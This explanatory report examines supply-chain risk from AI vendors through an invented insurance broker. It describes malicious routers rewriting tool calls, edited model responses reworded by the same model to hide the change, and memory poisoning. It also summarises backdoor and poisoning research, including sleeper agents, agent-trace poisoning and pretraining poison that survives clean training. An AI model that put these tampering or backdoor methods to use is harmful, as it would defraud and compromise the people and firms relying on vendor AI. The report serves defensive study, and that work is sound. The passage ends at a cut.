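# Supply-chain risk from third-party AI vendors: poisoned models and breached inference infrastructure

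## What does a company rely on when it builds AI from other firms into its work?

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations, data, software and machines behind an AI system's output. Most companies own little of theirs and buy from AI vendors, which are outside firms that supply a model, run one for customers, or sell a product built on one. These purchases create supply-chain risk because an attacker who breaks into a vendor may be able to steal from its customers, or change what their AI writes and does, without breaking into the customers' own computers.

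Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched more than 13,000 public documents and extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers and application builders. They started from 36 large model providers, so the map is most detailed around those, and it leaves out private deals that don't appear in public documents. Many of the firms hold several roles at once. A cloud company, for example, may supply the same customer with servers, its own models and applications.

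### Larkfield and its assistant

Larkfield, an invented insurance broker with 300 staff, keeps contracts, claims and client letters in a document workspace with a built-in AI assistant. The firm that sells the workspace rents the assistant's model from an inference provider. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer, and the provider does this for customers on its own or rented servers. Larkfield has no contract with the provider, and most of its staff have never heard of it. The provider is an embedded AI vendor, meaning one whose service works inside another company's product or workflow, often unseen by the user.

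The assistant is an agent, a model connected to tools that let it act as well as write. It acts through tool calls, which are structured instructions from the model that make software do something, such as send a message or run a command. Larkfield's assistant can open any file that the employee using it can open. It can also send email as that employee, because each employee has approved an OAuth grant, which allows one service to act in a user's account on another. The workspace vendor therefore holds a credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a system) for every mailbox.

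Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find a client's flood claim, summarise it and email the summary to the client. Notion, a real document workspace, has published how its own product handles a comparable question. A model turns the request into a search query, which runs against a database that holds a numerical representation of each page, and software ranks the pages it finds. A language model then receives the request and the best pages and generates the answer, which Notion formats for the screen. Larkfield's request follows the same path and ends with a tool call to the email service. Along the way, the workspace vendor's servers send the text of the flood claim to the inference provider's servers. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the machine running the model has to work on it in readable form.

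A product can rely on several inference providers. Notion names nine firms that host or serve large language models for it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Fireworks and Baseten, as well as other suppliers for web search, transcription and the storage of page representations. The model a user selects does not always determine which provider receives a request. According to Zed's *Subprocessor List*, the code editor may send requests to Anthropic for jobs such as summaries even when the user has picked another provider's model for chat.

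### The layers behind one answer

The answer Larkfield's employee received began with training data, the text and other examples from which a developer's software computed the model's weights. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Poisoning is tampering with the weights or the training data to change that behaviour. The developer saved the weights in a model file. Such files often include a chat template, a small script that formats each conversation before the model processes it. The inference provider copied the file to its servers, where serving software such as vLLM or SGLang loads the weights onto specialised chips and turns requests into answers.

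Requests may also pass through a gateway or a router on their way from the product to the provider. A gateway is software a company runs itself to send its requests to one or more model providers. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that malicious code in a widely used gateway library can end up in the path of every request. A router is an outside service that forwards requests to a choice of inference providers. Twism, a small software product, uses a router called OpenRouter. Twism's *AI Subprocessors* states that it restricts most of this traffic to providers that promise by contract not to train on the data or keep it.

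| Layer | Who usually controls it | What Larkfield can see or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model developer and its data suppliers | Whatever the developer publishes |
| Weights | Model developer, and anyone who later adapts the model | At most, a choice from a menu of models |
| Model file | Developer, the site that distributes it, and the provider that stores a copy | Nothing |
| Serving software | Outside programmers write it; the inference provider configures it | Nothing |
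| Hardware | Chip maker, and the cloud company or provider that owns the servers | Perhaps the region |
| Inference provider | Its own management and engineers | A name on a supplier list |
| Gateway or router | Workspace vendor (gateway) or an outside firm (router) | Usually nothing |
| Product | Workspace vendor | Settings, file permissions, the contract |

Larkfield's position is common. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a chain in which model providers, application developers and users each control different components, and possibly none of them can see the whole.

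A company can pay for more control over the AI it uses, but only up to a point. *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory* (2026) describes three ways financial institutions use AI models. An institution that runs a model itself controls the weights but still depends on outside programmers for the code that picks each next word. One that uses a cloud inference service cannot see the software that serves the model. One that calls a specialised financial model through its maker's interface leaves the whole process to that maker.

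Running the model in-house therefore replaces dependence on a vendor with dependence on outside software, and there is more of that software than it seems. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled an example system from 48 open-source projects with documented production use and found that it pulls in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. For every line in the 48 chosen projects, nearly four more come from packages that nobody selected. A small in-house installation would need only part of this composite system.

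### Three kinds of harm

Security specialists sort harms by whether the victim loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (March 2026), joint guidance from the cyber agencies of eight countries, applies all three categories to AI suppliers. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) add accountability, arguing that people must be able to trace and control what agents do on their behalf.

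Larkfield could be harmed in three ways. An intruder at the inference provider could read its data by copying prompts that contain claim files. Answers or actions could be changed, so that the summary gives the wrong settlement figure or the tool call sends the summary to the wrong address. The service could stop, leaving staff unable to use the assistant on the morning a claim falls due.

Reports of break-ins at AI vendors mostly concern exposed data, but readers can easily infer that the vendor's answers were altered too. Logs, backups and stored datasets lie outside the path that produces an answer, and a thief needs only read access to them. Changing Larkfield's answers requires write access to something on that path, such as the weights, the chat template, the serving software, the router or the product. A well-run provider keeps the two kinds of access separate. Notion's *Fireworks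 AI incident* (2026), for instance, told customers that a break-in at Notion's supplier Fireworks had exposed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces, and it reported no altered answers.

Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request. If the provider keeps the promise, an intruder finds no archive of old prompts. However, someone who controls the serving software can still alter the next answer.

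Theft is still serious because it can lead to tampering. The Fireworks intruders also took secrets, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, and a stolen credential with write permission can let an intruder who could only read data change it. Tampering can also lead to theft, since an attacker who can change an AI agent's tool calls can have the agent email out the files it is able to open. Tampering is harder to notice than theft because a false summary looks much like a true one. Proof that someone read the data doesn't show whether they altered any answers, so investigators need separate evidence of what the intruder could write to and whether anything there changed.

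### How AI components differ from ordinary software

Companies have years of practice checking the software they import, and many of those checks start with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. A hash can confirm that a download is intact. For some open-source software, the same source code and build tools produce an identical file each time, so an outsider can also rebuild the program and compare hashes. A mismatch exposes tampering in the maker's build system.

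Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this check does not work for trained weights. Tiny differences in calculation accumulate over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same recipe on the same machines produce different weights, and a mismatch is not proof of tampering. In their example, an attacker inside a developer's training cluster plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions. The developer then publishes the file in good faith, with a correct hash and even a valid signature (a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key approved the file and that it has not changed since). NCSC New Zealand also cautions that hashes and signatures confirm that a file matches what its source released, but do not cover modifications made before release.

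A customer cannot rebuild a closed commercial program either, but its maker can at least try, and engineers can take the program apart and trace its instructions. The maker of a model cannot reproduce the weights file, and inspecting the billions of numbers in it does not by itself show how the model will behave.

The remaining way to check a model is to run it and see what it does, but outputs vary between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes giving an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose the most probable next token (a word or piece of one). The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight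 as "New York City".

The answers varied because the server was also handling other people's requests. It processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which can change the result because computers round. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When the researchers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a partly tuned version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a deterministic mode since added to SGLang. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, 2025) measures how outputs also differ across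 hardware, software and numerical precision.

A model's answers to the same question vary by default, but engineers can prevent this under controlled conditions. For a hosted model, only the provider can prevent the variation, and doing so slows the model down. Unless the provider has done so, a customer who gets two different answers to one question cannot tell from the difference whether the model has been tampered with.

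Faults in AI components also tend to go unnoticed. A mismatched software package usually stops a program with an error message. In an example from Cesarano and Monperrus, the operators of a document search system replace the model that computes page representations but forget to rebuild the index. The system keeps running and returns plausible but less relevant pages, and monitoring of speed and error rates does not detect the problem. A provider can also replace the model behind an unchanged name, and the customer can roll back its own prompts and settings but not the provider's model. Some providers offer fixed, dated versions, though they still decide when to retire them. Version labels are not fully reliable even for the surrounding software. Yang and colleagues note that build numbers and moving "latest" tags interfere with the tools that look up known flaws.

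The remaining difference is that one model may descend from several others. A developer can merge models by averaging their weights, or use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. More often, other models write, filter or grade the training data. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, used an AI agent to trace these links through public documents for four unusually well-documented releases. For Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, they verified 481 dependencies on models and datasets, three quarters of them from outside the institute. Some chains in the full graph of links went back eight steps. In a shorter chain, the small model SmolLM3 was trained on a mathematics dataset filtered by a classifier, which was itself trained on ratings by Meta's Llama 3, a model that SmolLM3's own documentation does not mention.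 The developers themselves had not known about several of the links.

These counts measure exposure, not infection. An attacker could have tampered with any of the ancestors, but experiments would have to show whether the tampering survives in the descendant. The counts are also a lower bound, because the method finds only documented ancestors. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent.

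## How can a compromised vendor put harmful content into a customer's work?

An attacker with write access to an AI vendor's systems can change the model's input, replace the model, or edit its output. In each case, the customer receives a normal-looking answer in the usual place.

Suppose a contractor has dried out a client's flooded shop and sent Larkfield an invoice for £18,400, which Larkfield will pay out of the claim money. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the invoice and email the summary to the accounts team.

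### From the request to the screen

The workspace vendor's software first assembles the prompt. It starts with standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which the vendor writes once and puts before every request, then adds the employee's request and the documents the search returned, in this case the invoice. An attacker who can edit the standing instructions can affect every customer by adding one sentence. An attacker who can write to the search index could instead give the model a forged invoice, which it would summarise accurately. Some products also get data from outside services, and *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models* (2024) showed that such services can change a model's output without the user noticing.

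A router that passes prompts to an inference provider can change any part of them. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers that sell access to other firms' models, which they call relays. For identical requests, five of the relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the model makers' own services did. Either an added block of standing instructions or a false token count could explain the surplus, and the customer cannot tell which.

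The provider's serving software then formats the prompt and runs the model. An attacker who controls that software could send the request to a different model, perhaps one with poisoned weights, or edit the genuine answer. The attacker can edit both the summary and the tool call, which contains the email's recipient, subject and body.

The answer travels back through the same firms, and each has another chance to change it. The last place it can be changed is the user's browser. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical retailer whose website loads a chatbot script from an outside vendor. An attacker who compromises the script can use it to steal shoppers' prompts and session tokens (the credentials that keep a visitor logged in). The example is about theft, but a script running inside the page could also rewrite the displayed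 answer, even if every server had handled it correctly.

| What the attacker changes | What happens to the invoice request | What an investigator could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The model follows an added rule about where payments go | The prompt the workspace vendor meant to send, and the prompt the model received |
| Retrieved documents | The model summarises a forged invoice | The retrieved text and the original PDF |
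| The model | A weaker or tampered model writes the summary | The model the vendor requested, and the provider's record of which one ran |
| The finished text | One number in a correct summary changes | The provider's copy of the answer and the text on the screen |
| Tool-call arguments | The email goes to a different address | The provider's copy of the tool call and the email service's log |

Most of these comparisons need records from two firms, and a provider that keeps its promise of zero data retention will have deleted its copy.

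An attacker who changes a model's input relies on the model to follow the added instruction, which it may ignore or refuse. Changing the output after the model generates it avoids this problem. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that safety training limits what a model generates but cannot prevent a later edit. On one benchmark of general-purpose agents, they redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks by changing a single field of the model's response. Prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, worked in 42.6%.

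A crude edit can leave a clue, such as an explanation that describes a different command from the one in the tool call. Luo and colleagues removed the clue by sending the edited draft back to the same model with the customer's own key and having it reword everything except the altered field. The final text reads like the model's writing because the model wrote most of it.

### Why the customer's software accepts the result

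Encryption doesn't stop any of this, because an attacker on a machine where an encrypted connection ends can change the text before it is encrypted again for the next connection. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that a router ends the customer's encrypted connection, handles the message in readable form, and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. Even without a router, Larkfield's request crosses at least two such connections, one to the workspace vendor and one from there to the provider. The security checks on both succeed because each connection reaches the correct machine.

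The chain of vendors may be longer than the customer knows. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, repeats an example from *Your Agent Is Mine*, a 2026 study of malicious routers by Liu, Shou and colleagues. A developer buys model access from a marketplace reseller, the only vendor the developer chose. The reseller gets access from an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, which forwards the request to the firm that runs the model.

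Software that receives a tool call checks only its form. The call must name a tool that exists and fill in its fields correctly, so a call with an attacker's email address in place of the accounts team's would pass. According to Luo and colleagues, the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and Continue all act on tool calls without checking where they came from.

Email has a partial remedy for the same problem. Under a standard called DKIM, the sender's mail domain signs each message, so the recipient can detect whether a server changed it along the way. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues found no major model provider that signs its tool calls. Luo and colleagues built a similar scheme for model responses. The provider signs only the parts of an answer that software will execute, and a small program on the customer's machine checks the signature. In their tests on a widely used open-source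 router, the scheme rejected every altered response and no genuine ones, and it added 0.0167% to the response time. It depends on providers adopting it, because only they can add the signature.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature that ties a particular request to a particular answer, but it would not show whether the answer is true, whether the provider added hidden instructions, or which weights produced the text. The signature would still be valid if an intruder at the inference provider changed the answer before the provider's software signed it. Larkfield might never see the signature, because the workspace vendor receives the provider's answer and reformats it for the screen.

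### Text that misleads a person

The contractor's invoice lists a bank account ending in 4471, but the assistant's summary replaces it with the attacker's account, ending in 9026. The contractor's name, the amount, the due date and the description of the work are all correct. The accounts team pays £18,400 into the wrong account, and nobody notices until the contractor asks where the money is.

This attack works even if the assistant has no permission to send email or take any other action. A simple program that finds and replaces account numbers could carry it out without anyone reading the traffic. A virus scanner would not detect it, because the answer contains no code. The original PDF is still correct, and anyone who opened it would catch the change, but people ask for a summary to avoid opening the file.

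An omission can be harder to catch than a wrong account number because it may not contradict anything on record. A summary of a client's policy could leave out the flood exclusion and still contain only true sentences, but a broker who relied on it would give the client bad advice.

### Output that software executes

The attacker could also leave the summary alone and change the tool call, so that the email goes to an outside address with the invoice attached. The employee might see only a notice that the assistant sent the message.

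The risk is greater for programmers, because a coding agent can run commands on their computers. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode through a router that inserted malicious tool calls into the model's responses. They wrote 400 such calls, ranging from credential theft to deliberately faulty code, and tried each one in three real bug-fixing tasks. Without added defences, none of the agents blocked any of the calls in any configuration tested.

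Some of those configurations include safeguards. Claude Code's planning mode restricts the agent to reading, but it does so through an instruction in the prompt, which has no effect on a tool call that the router adds afterwards. Other settings have a model review each action, but the review requests went through the same router. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one, so the result doesn't show how much an attentive programmer would catch.

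The programmer may have little reason to be suspicious. In a further test with Claude Code, Fu and colleagues found that the agent's success rate on its original task fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points after the malicious call, depending on the model.

Luo and colleagues made a less visible change, altering one field in the model's answer so that a bug fix still worked but contained a security weakness. On real bugs from Django, a popular framework for building websites, the altered code defeated a hidden security check in 69% of cases while passing the public tests. On a larger collection of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests carried the weakness. The public tests check whether the code works, not whether it is secure, so the agent reported a verified fix.

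### Content that later requests read

An altered answer normally affects one piece of work, but it can do more damage if the customer's systems store it. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to add the contractor to a shared page of approved suppliers, and the attacker changes the account number before it reaches the page. A month later a colleague asks how to pay the contractor, the search finds the page, and the model repeats the false number. This can happen even after the workspace vendor has removed the intruder, or after Larkfield has moved its documents to another AI vendor.

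Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to later prompts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document retrieved during a routine web search can corrupt this memory and influence an unrelated conversation weeks later, with nothing unusual to detect at either point. Chu also cites an experiment called MINJA, in which attackers who could only send queries to an agent succeeded in planting memory entries 98.2% of the time. The figure does not measure how often those entries later caused harm. An intruder who controls the vendor's memory software could write entries directly, without having to trick the agent.

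Stored text can contain instructions as well as false facts. In another invented example from Singh and colleagues, an attacker hides instructions in a public support page that a company's assistant searches. Employees who later ask a related question receive an answer containing a malicious link. If an employee saves a summary that an attacker has altered, it could work the same way and affect answers to questions the attacker never saw. After removing the intruder, someone therefore also has to find the pages and memory entries that the assistant wrote during the break-in.

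### How many routers alter answers

Liu and colleagues bought 28 paid routers from the online marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's description of the full paper, the researchers opened an account for each router and ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, using tasks that made the agent run commands, install packages and edit files. They executed every tool call the router returned and monitored network connections, file changes and running programs. A separate agent then classified anything suspicious.

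The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package under an attacker's control. To detect theft, they planted canary tokens, fake secrets whose use reveals that someone has obtained them. The tokens included credentials for Amazon's cloud, and the researchers counted a router as stealing them only if a credential it had handled later led to activity on the cloud account.

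| What the routers did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote tool calls into malicious ones | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the rewriting until certain conditions held | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The nine routers caught tampering were about 2% of the 428 tested. Only one of the nine was a paid router, and one case is too few to show whether paying for access makes tampering more or less likely. Two of the routers hid their behaviour. One altered nothing until it had handled 50 requests. The other acted only when an agent was running commands without asking for approval, and only on software projects written in Rust or Go. A short test would have missed both, and other routers in the sample may have had conditions that the researchers never met.

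The sample comes mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates account for most of the free routers. The sample leaves out enterprise services, so the 2% is a poor guide to the kind of provider Larkfield's workspace vendor would use. The definition of an attack is also narrow, so a router that changed the account number in an invoice summary would not have counted.

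Wu and colleagues tested a different part of the market, relays with English-language sites, and found no confirmed injections in the 3,332 responses they screened. They sent harmless requests for code and setup instructions in October 2026, then repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls even though the requests had switched tools off. Of these 30 calls, 24 came from one relay, and all named a dummy tool that did nothing. No such calls appeared in the second round, and the researchers could not determine whether the relay or a service behind it had caused them. The researchers did not execute commands or include credentials, so they would have missed attacks triggered by either. The two studies are compatible, and neither gives an injection rate for the whole market.

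Another part of the study by Liu and colleagues comes closer to showing what an intruder at a vendor could do. They set up poorly secured relays as decoys on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses, and other people's agents began sending traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Crosley, the researchers could have inserted a command into any of those sessions, and in 401 of them the agent was already running commands without asking for approval. The users had connected to some other service and could not see that their traffic passed through a decoy.

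### Confirmed cases of altered answers

The nine routers show that tampering with answers happens outside the laboratory, but Liu and colleagues were looking for malicious routers, not honest vendors that an outsider had broken into.

Accounts of two vendor compromises describe theft. Notion reported no altered answers after the break-in at Fireworks. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, that code had access to every request and response on affected systems, so it could have changed answers, but Fu and colleagues describe it as collecting credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

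Two incidents from 2025 come closer. In May, xAI said someone had changed the standing instructions of its Grok chatbot on X without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Users received the altered answers, but xAI called the change a violation of its internal policies and did not report an outside break-in. In July, an outsider got instructions for deleting files and cloud resources into a released version of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. Amazon said the code did not run because it contained an error.

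None of these is a confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a vendor and changing the answers its customers received. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that this has not happened. If Larkfield's accounts team traced a lost payment to one wrong number in a summary, they would probably assume the model had made an ordinary mistake, and they would have no signed original to check the summary against.

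## How can a model be trained to misbehave for an attacker?

A backdoor in a model's weights works without the attacker controlling a server, because every copy of the weights file contains the hidden behaviour. An attacker who instead edits answers in transit must keep control of a server for as long as the attack lasts.

Suppose the model behind Larkfield's assistant copies account numbers correctly from every invoice except those of one building contractor, where it substitutes the attacker's number. The contractor's name is the trigger, the input or situation that sets off a backdoor. Substituting the account number is the payload, the behaviour the attacker wanted. Nobody tampers with the invoice, the prompt or the finished answer, and the provider's servers run the right software. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a model as having learned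 a conditional instruction, which makes it different from a file that contains malicious code.

### Definition and measures

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, define a backdoor by two conditions. Let f₀ be the original model and f the tampered one. For an ordinary input x with the correct output y, let T(x) be the same input with the trigger added, and P(y) the output the attacker wants instead. Then:

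- f(x) ≈ f₀(x), so without the trigger the tampered model works about as well as the original.
- f(T(x)) = P(y), so with the trigger it produces the attacker's output.

Researchers usually report one number for each condition. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. The loss of ordinary performance is the original model's score on normal tasks minus the tampered model's. If Larkfield's model changes the account number on 180 of the contractor's 200 invoices, the attack success rate is 90%. If it summarises 94% of all other invoices correctly and the original model summarised 95% correctly, the loss is one percentage point. Some studies add a false-trigger rate, which is how often the payload appears without the trigger. An attacker wants this rate close to zero, since a wrong account number on someone else's invoice could reveal the backdoor.

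### From road signs to sleeper agents

Researchers have known since 2017 that a supplied model can carry a backdoor (Haryati and Zychlinski, *Model-as-a-Trojan*, 2026). That year, *BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues, described a road-sign classifier that labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them. The backdoor still did damage after the researchers retrained the network for another country's signs.

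In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with security holes when it gave another. Further training on good examples, training on human feedback and training against deliberately provoked bad behaviour all failed to remove the backdoor. The researchers had full control of the training, so the study did not show how an outsider could insert a backdoor.

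Later training often leaves a backdoor in place. Training changes the weights when the model's output is worse than it should be, but if the trigger never appears in the new examples, the model already behaves well on them and nothing corrects the hidden behaviour. A developer who knew the trigger could train the behaviour away, but would already have found the backdoor.

### The 250-document study

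Developers train large language models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, most of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn the model into a useful assistant. Almost anyone can publish a web page, so pretraining is the stage outsiders can influence most easily.

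About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 paper by Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had mostly assumed for years that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, so that the number of poisoned documents would have to grow in proportion to the data.

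The pretraining experiments used a very simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. This would be a nuisance for Larkfield and could take a service down, but it would not redirect a payment. The experiments showed that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. They did not establish that 250 documents could make a model steal files or run commands, or that the same number would be enough to poison the much larger models that companies buy.

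### Three ways into an agent's training

A backdoored agent can take harmful actions as well as produce bad text, because software carries out its tool calls. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on examples of a particular kind of work. For an agent, each example is a trace, which records what the agent saw at each step and what it did next. They tested their agents on simulated websites and in a simulated shop, where the agent uses tools to handle customer requests. The main payload was a tool call that sent private information, such as the customer's details, to the attacker's server.

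#### Poisoned data

An attacker can pose as a supplier of traces. For the shop, Boisvert and colleagues mixed poisoned traces into 4,000 clean ones and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned traces, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. For the websites, where the clean dataset held about 45,000 examples, the attack worked 99% of the time with 454 poisoned examples, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. The poisoned agents did their ordinary work about as well as agents trained on clean data.

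The attack succeeded more often on the larger models tested. With 200 poisoned traces, it worked 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The choice of trigger and payload made a large difference. At a 5% poisoning rate on the websites, a trigger written as natural text succeeded 98% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length succeeded only 8% of the time. When the payload instead sent the agent to the attacker's website, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which is much more likely to attract attention than a payload that lets the agent finish its job.

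#### Poisoned weights

An attacker can also publish a backdoored model and wait for developers to build on it. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on clean data. In the shop setting, they used up to 5,000 examples, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. In the website setting, they used the original dataset with every poisoned example removed, and the attack succeeded every time.

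Half of the training examples for the shop and a quarter of those for the websites were poisoned. These are very high shares, so the result is weak evidence about weaker backdoors. A separate test started with a model trained on 5% poisoned examples and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed 200 clean tasks. After three rounds, the agent completed 45% of its test tasks, up from 35%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The backdoor never reduced the agent's reward, so the training did not discourage it.

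#### Poisoned environments

The third route requires no access to the training data or the weights. Developers often record a strong "teacher" model as it uses websites and tools, then train a cheaper "student" model on the recorded traces. An attacker who controls one of those websites can hide instructions in a page. If the teacher follows them, the trace records the harmful action as if it were normal work, and the student learns to repeat it.

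In the shop, 200 traces of this kind among 4,000 gave a success rate of 100%. On the websites, 1,242 such traces among 54,000 gave a rate of 92%, even though other models had labelled and graded the traces and discarded the poor ones.

The hidden instructions also served as the trigger in the final test, so the attack resembles ordinary prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues therefore showed the same instructions to the student models before fine-tuning. The models obeyed 17% of the time in the shop and 41% on the websites. After fine-tuning on the poisoned traces, they obeyed almost every time. The experiment does not show whether an attacker could use this route to plant an innocent-looking trigger.

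### Teaching an agent through public text

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an outsider who can only publish text could plant a harmful action in an agent. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time without altering the model again.

The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, about half a million poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text. Each model then went through three steps of post-training without poisoned data: training on examples of good answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

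Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents were sample conversations in which the trigger appeared and an assistant replied with the command. Others looked like changelogs, forum answers or notes on software changes, and simply stated that the command belonged with the trigger. The plain statements worked far better. With one kind of trigger, they led the 4-billion-parameter model to produce the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the sample conversations. The researchers suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of reply but leave a false belief uncorrected, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, the poison that survives clean conversations is also harder to filter out of training data, because a plain statement in an ordinary document is harder to spot than a fake conversation.

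They also tried two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear on that company's machines without the attacker doing anything. The table gives results for the plain statements after all the clean training.

| Model size (parameters) | Company path, at least once in 32 tries | Company path, per try | Unusual characters, at least once in 32 tries | Unusual characters, per try |
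|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Any one request has a 50.9% chance of running the attacker's command. The 92.7% is the share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 tries. That measure makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger day after day, but it depends on how the successes are spread. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 tries (1 − 0.982³²). The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered in particular prompts or training runs.

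The two triggers were also tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The prompts with company paths were setup requests, and the example Hu and colleagues print asks the agent to use a remote setup script. A command that downloads and runs a script fits such a request well. For the unusual characters, they excluded download and installation tasks. The main controls also used other shell tasks, so they don't show how often a model with the company-path backdoor would run the command during setup work for a different company.

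The command depended on both the poisoning and the trigger. Models without the poison never produced it, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without a trigger. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

The clean post-training did very little to counter the backdoor. With the company path, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate over 32 tries was 30% right after pretraining, when it could not yet handle the chat format. The rate rose to 92% after training on good answers and stayed there through the other two steps. Post-training taught the model to act as an agent, and the backdoor became more effective as the model gained that skill.

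Using fewer poisoned documents had a much smaller effect. With 2,500 documents and the unusual characters, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. That figure is from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents scored lower, at 0.8%, so both numbers are rough. They suggest that planting a precise action takes many more documents than making a model produce gibberish.

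Success rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable. That is a long extrapolation from three small models, and results varied between training runs. With the company path, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random starting point scored between 24% and 84%. Hu and colleagues also assumed that the poisoned documents would reach the training data. They cite other work showing ways to get such text into realistic web collections, but a commercial developer's filters might remove some of it.

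### Poisoned models offered for download

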